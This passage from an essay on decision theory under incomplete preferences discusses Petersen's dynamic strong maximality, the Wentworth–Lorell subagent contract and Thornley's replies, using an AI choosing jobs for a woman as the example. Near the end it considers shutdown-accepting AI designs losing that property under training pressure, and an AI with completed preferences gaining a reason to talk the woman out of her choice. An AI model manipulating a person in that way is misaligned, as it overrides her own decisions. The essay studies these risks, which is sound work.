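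Sami Petersen proposes a rule called dynamic strong maximality in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. At each point, the agent first applies Richard Bradley's strong maximality to the plans it can still carry out, which keeps exactly the unbeaten plans if preferences are transitive. Among these, it may follow any plan that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. After a swap from A to B, both keeping B and moving on to A− are unbeaten, but A beat A− earlier, so the agent keeps B. The agent uses earlier comparisons only to choose among plans that pass strong maximality, so it never has to choose against its preferences.

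Petersen proves that this rule prevents both kinds of failure, sure losses and missed sure gains, for three kinds of agent:

- A naive agent makes a new plan at every step. If there is no uncertainty, it can reach all the results that it would have accepted at the start, and no others. This consistency also holds with chance events, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
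- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards. Strong maximality alone can fail here, but the dynamic version succeeds, even when the probability of an event depends on the agent's later plans, as it would if someone predicted them and acted on the prediction.
- A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out whatever happens, so it never follows a plan that was beaten from the beginning.

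*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls the psychological feasibility of resolute choice a fundamental problem, because a plan may require a person to do what she would now rather not do. The difficulty is smaller for an AI choosing on the woman's behalf, because keeping B instead of A− doesn't go against any of her preferences, and software can easily store a plan.

Petersen also shows that an agent with no foresight can't be forced into a sure loss if it applies strong maximality at every step and there is no uncertainty. It may still end up with one, as the AI did when it swapped A for B and then B for A−. Petersen lists a paper on the same subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

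### A bargain over pizza

John Wentworth once argued that nothing was wrong with an agent that has gaps in its preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract this; they now think such an agent would get rid of the gaps. They represent the agent's utility functions as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
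|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they have the same kind of gap in their preferences as the woman with A, A− and B. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which both give up these vetoes. Over many trades, mushroom turns into anchovy and anchovy into pepperoni, so the pair ends up with less mushroom and more pepperoni. If one kind of trade comes up more often than the other, the contract can make giving up a veto random, with odds that keep the chance of anchovy the same.

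To see how this works in numbers, suppose that they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. John always gives up his veto, and David gives his up with probability 2/3, decided once at the start. The chances of ending with each topping are then:

| Topping | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 |
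| Anchovy | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The contract moves a probability of 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises both expected utilities by 3/64 because each man's utility for pepperoni is 1 higher than for mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with this kind of gap are unstable, and that an agent will commit itself to a complete ranking, such as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. They call their argument a sketch and note that it may need changes if John and David expect different offers, or if they sometimes want a topping only to trade it later.

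The contract improves the pair's overall chances, but not the result for any particular list of three offers. For each list, either the final topping is the same with and without the contract, or one man prefers the new topping and the other prefers the old one. For example, if the offers are mushroom, anchovy and mushroom, the pair ends with mushroom under the vetoes and anchovy under the contract. No list gives them pepperoni where they would have had mushroom.

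Whether the contract is an improvement for someone with incomplete preferences therefore depends on who is right about the signing bonus in one of two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson defend the principle that a person must prefer a gamble if it improves her overall chances in this way, which would require her to prefer the contract. Someone who accepts the rival principle, Competitiveness, could decline it. An AI that represents the woman by a set of utility functions has to prefer the contract, as Francis and Gustafsson's principle requires, because both functions give it a higher expected utility.

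### What the agent can foresee

Thornley replies in the comments on the post that the example depends on John and David vetoing each trade without looking ahead. Under Caprice, an agent that knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will make at least the first swap without any contract, though it may then stop at anchovy. An agent that doesn't look ahead misses the pepperoni but doesn't know it, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer who looks ahead on behalf of an agent that can't might complete the agent's preferences, but says this is different from the usual claim that advanced agents will do it themselves.

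Even a designer may gain nothing. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B would later give it access to A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other, choosing A would later give it access to B+, a better version of B, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of a mistake is

$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5,$$

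so no fixed ranking of A and B helps. If the odds are 60 to 40, committing the agent to B lowers the chance of a mistake to 40%. To go lower, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and then it can follow Caprice.

Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades will come. He thinks small decision trees, in which every later offer is known, are a poor model of the real world. Thornley extends his own rule to cover this uncertainty by having the agent treat its later choices as chance events. Suppose the woman holds A−, and moving to B gives her a chance $r$ of a later offer of A, which the AI would accept. Moving to B is then a lottery that scores $2 + 8r$ on career and $10 - 8r$ on home. It beats A− only if $r$ is at least 7/8. If $r$ is 1/2, it scores 6 on both, which she can't rank against A−'s 9 and 1, so an AI that keeps A− hasn't missed a sure gain.

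One commenter on the post objects that the contract also works only if people can reverse their decisions. John and David can trade anchovy away again, but a person who contracts to die so that someone else can live can't receive the other half of the bargain. Another commenter replies that this only means some trades have a probability of zero, and that a preference about a trade that never arises doesn't affect behaviour. Career choices fall between these cases, because the woman can leave B, but A's employer may have filled the post by then.

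### Does a good plan amount to a complete ranking?

A different worry is that Thornley's and Petersen's rules prevent losses only by making the agent act as if its preferences were complete. The memory rule seems to do this gradually. Once the agent has given up A for B, it will always keep B rather than switch to A−, as it would if it preferred B. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader calls this completing one's preferences lazily. Thornley agrees that the rule moves the agent toward complete preferences, but says that the agent would need to face a very wide range of choices before its ranking had no gaps.

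Petersen uses "trammelling" to describe how repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face. If ending with A and ending with B are both permissible at the start, the agent picks one and follows a plan to reach it. Its later steps are predictable, but it was free to pick the other plan and might do so if it faced the same choice again.

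Offers that the AI never considered are harder to handle. Suppose it takes B over A and then gets an unexpected offer of A−. To avoid ever taking something worse than what it knew it could have had, it must keep B, even though the human can't rank B and A−. Petersen proves that such effects are limited. If no new outcomes appear, nothing changes. If new ones do appear, the AI may still choose between any unranked options that no other option beats.

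Petersen also gives a minimum number of outcomes among which the choice always stays open. If the outcomes can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but no two from different groups, the minimum is the number of groups. The woman's options can't be sorted this way if they include unemployment, because she can compare unemployment with both A and B but can't compare A with B. The more general result still covers her choice between A and B when no option is better than either.

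In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the rule completes the preferences all at once, when the agent picks its plan, and that the agent's behaviour from then on is what matters in practice. Petersen replies that behaviour reveals little about preferences. An agent that picks B today when offered A, A+ and B may pick A+ tomorrow, which it wouldn't do if it strictly preferred B.

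Jeremy Gillen put a similar objection to Zhi-Xuan in an online exchange in 2024, after Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had used Thornley's arguments in their paper on alignment. If designers are happy with any of several complete rankings, Gillen said, they could pick one at random and build it in. Petersen's rule just lets the AI pick one right before it acts. Zhi-Xuan conceded that such an agent might seem to have complete preferences once it had committed to a plan, but doubted that these would be preferences over the same things.

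Gillen also gave an example that fits the job offers well. Suppose B is available for certain, and the alternative will be A with probability 90% and A− with probability 10%. An AI that tosses a fair coin in either case ends with A 45% of the time, A− 5% of the time and B 50% of the time. It could instead commit to taking B whenever the alternative is A−, and to taking B with probability 4/9 when the alternative is A. The chance of B is still $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac49 = 0.5$, but the chance of A rises to 50% and the AI never ends with A−. Both expected utilities rise from 5.95 to 6. Zhi-Xuan had first responded to Gillen's general argument by doubting that an agent should assign probabilities to its own future decisions. Gillen answered that these decisions are events like any others.

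The committed AI behaves like one with equal weights on career and home, which values A and B at 6 and A− at 5. Such weights exist because, when an AI can randomise among a finite set of plans, the lotteries it can bring about form a polyhedron, and by Aumann's corrected theorem every unbeaten lottery in a polyhedron maximises some Aumann utility. The coin-tossing AI failed because no single pair of weights fits its choices. Taking B over A requires a career weight of at most 1/2, while taking A− over B requires at least 9/16.

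Gillen and Wentworth are therefore largely right about behaviour. The more of the woman's life an AI covers with a single plan, the closer its choices come to those of an AI with fixed weights. Without randomisation there are exceptions, such as a plan that ends in C, which no Aumann utility ranks first. The loss from deviating can also be small. In Gillen's example it is 0.05 on each function, and the coin-tossing AI never ends up with a job that she ranks below the one on offer at the time.

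### Would the AI keep the gaps?

An AI that shares the woman's incomplete preferences can avoid every sure loss without completing them, but it may have no reason to keep them incomplete. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley grants that his agent might be indifferent to completing its preferences, because doing so wouldn't lead to anything it now disprefers, and says he is still looking for a way around this. This matters to him partly because he has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AIs that accept being shut down. If the agent is indifferent, slight pressure could be enough to make its preferences complete. That pressure might come from training that rewards quick and consistent answers, or from a developer who finds a single utility function easier to maintain.

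Whether this would wrong the woman depends on which preferences the AI fills in. For small recurring choices, such as which printer paper to buy, she probably gains if the AI commits to a consistent policy, because inconsistent choices waste money without giving her anything she wants. A commitment about her career is different, because going from A− to A through B means taking a job she doesn't prefer to her own, and she would be stuck there if A's employer changed its mind. If the AI is 90% sure of the later offer, both utility functions favor the plan, but she should decide whether to take that risk.

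The bargain analogy can mislead because the career-weighted and home-weighted functions can't consent to a contract or enforce one, as John and David can. Wentworth and Lorell leave open which complete ranking would come out of the negotiation. Her preferences don't determine it either, so a bargain inside the software gives the result no more authority than any other choice of weights would.

Filling the gap in her preferences would wrong her most clearly if she later made up her mind. Suppose she decides in the spring that she wants B after all. If the AI has filled the gap with a weight of 0.6 on career, it assigns B a utility 1.6 lower than A's, so it has a reason to talk her out of B. If it has only committed itself to a plan for getting A, it has no such reason and can drop the plan. An AI should therefore store any such plan as its own decision, not as her preference.
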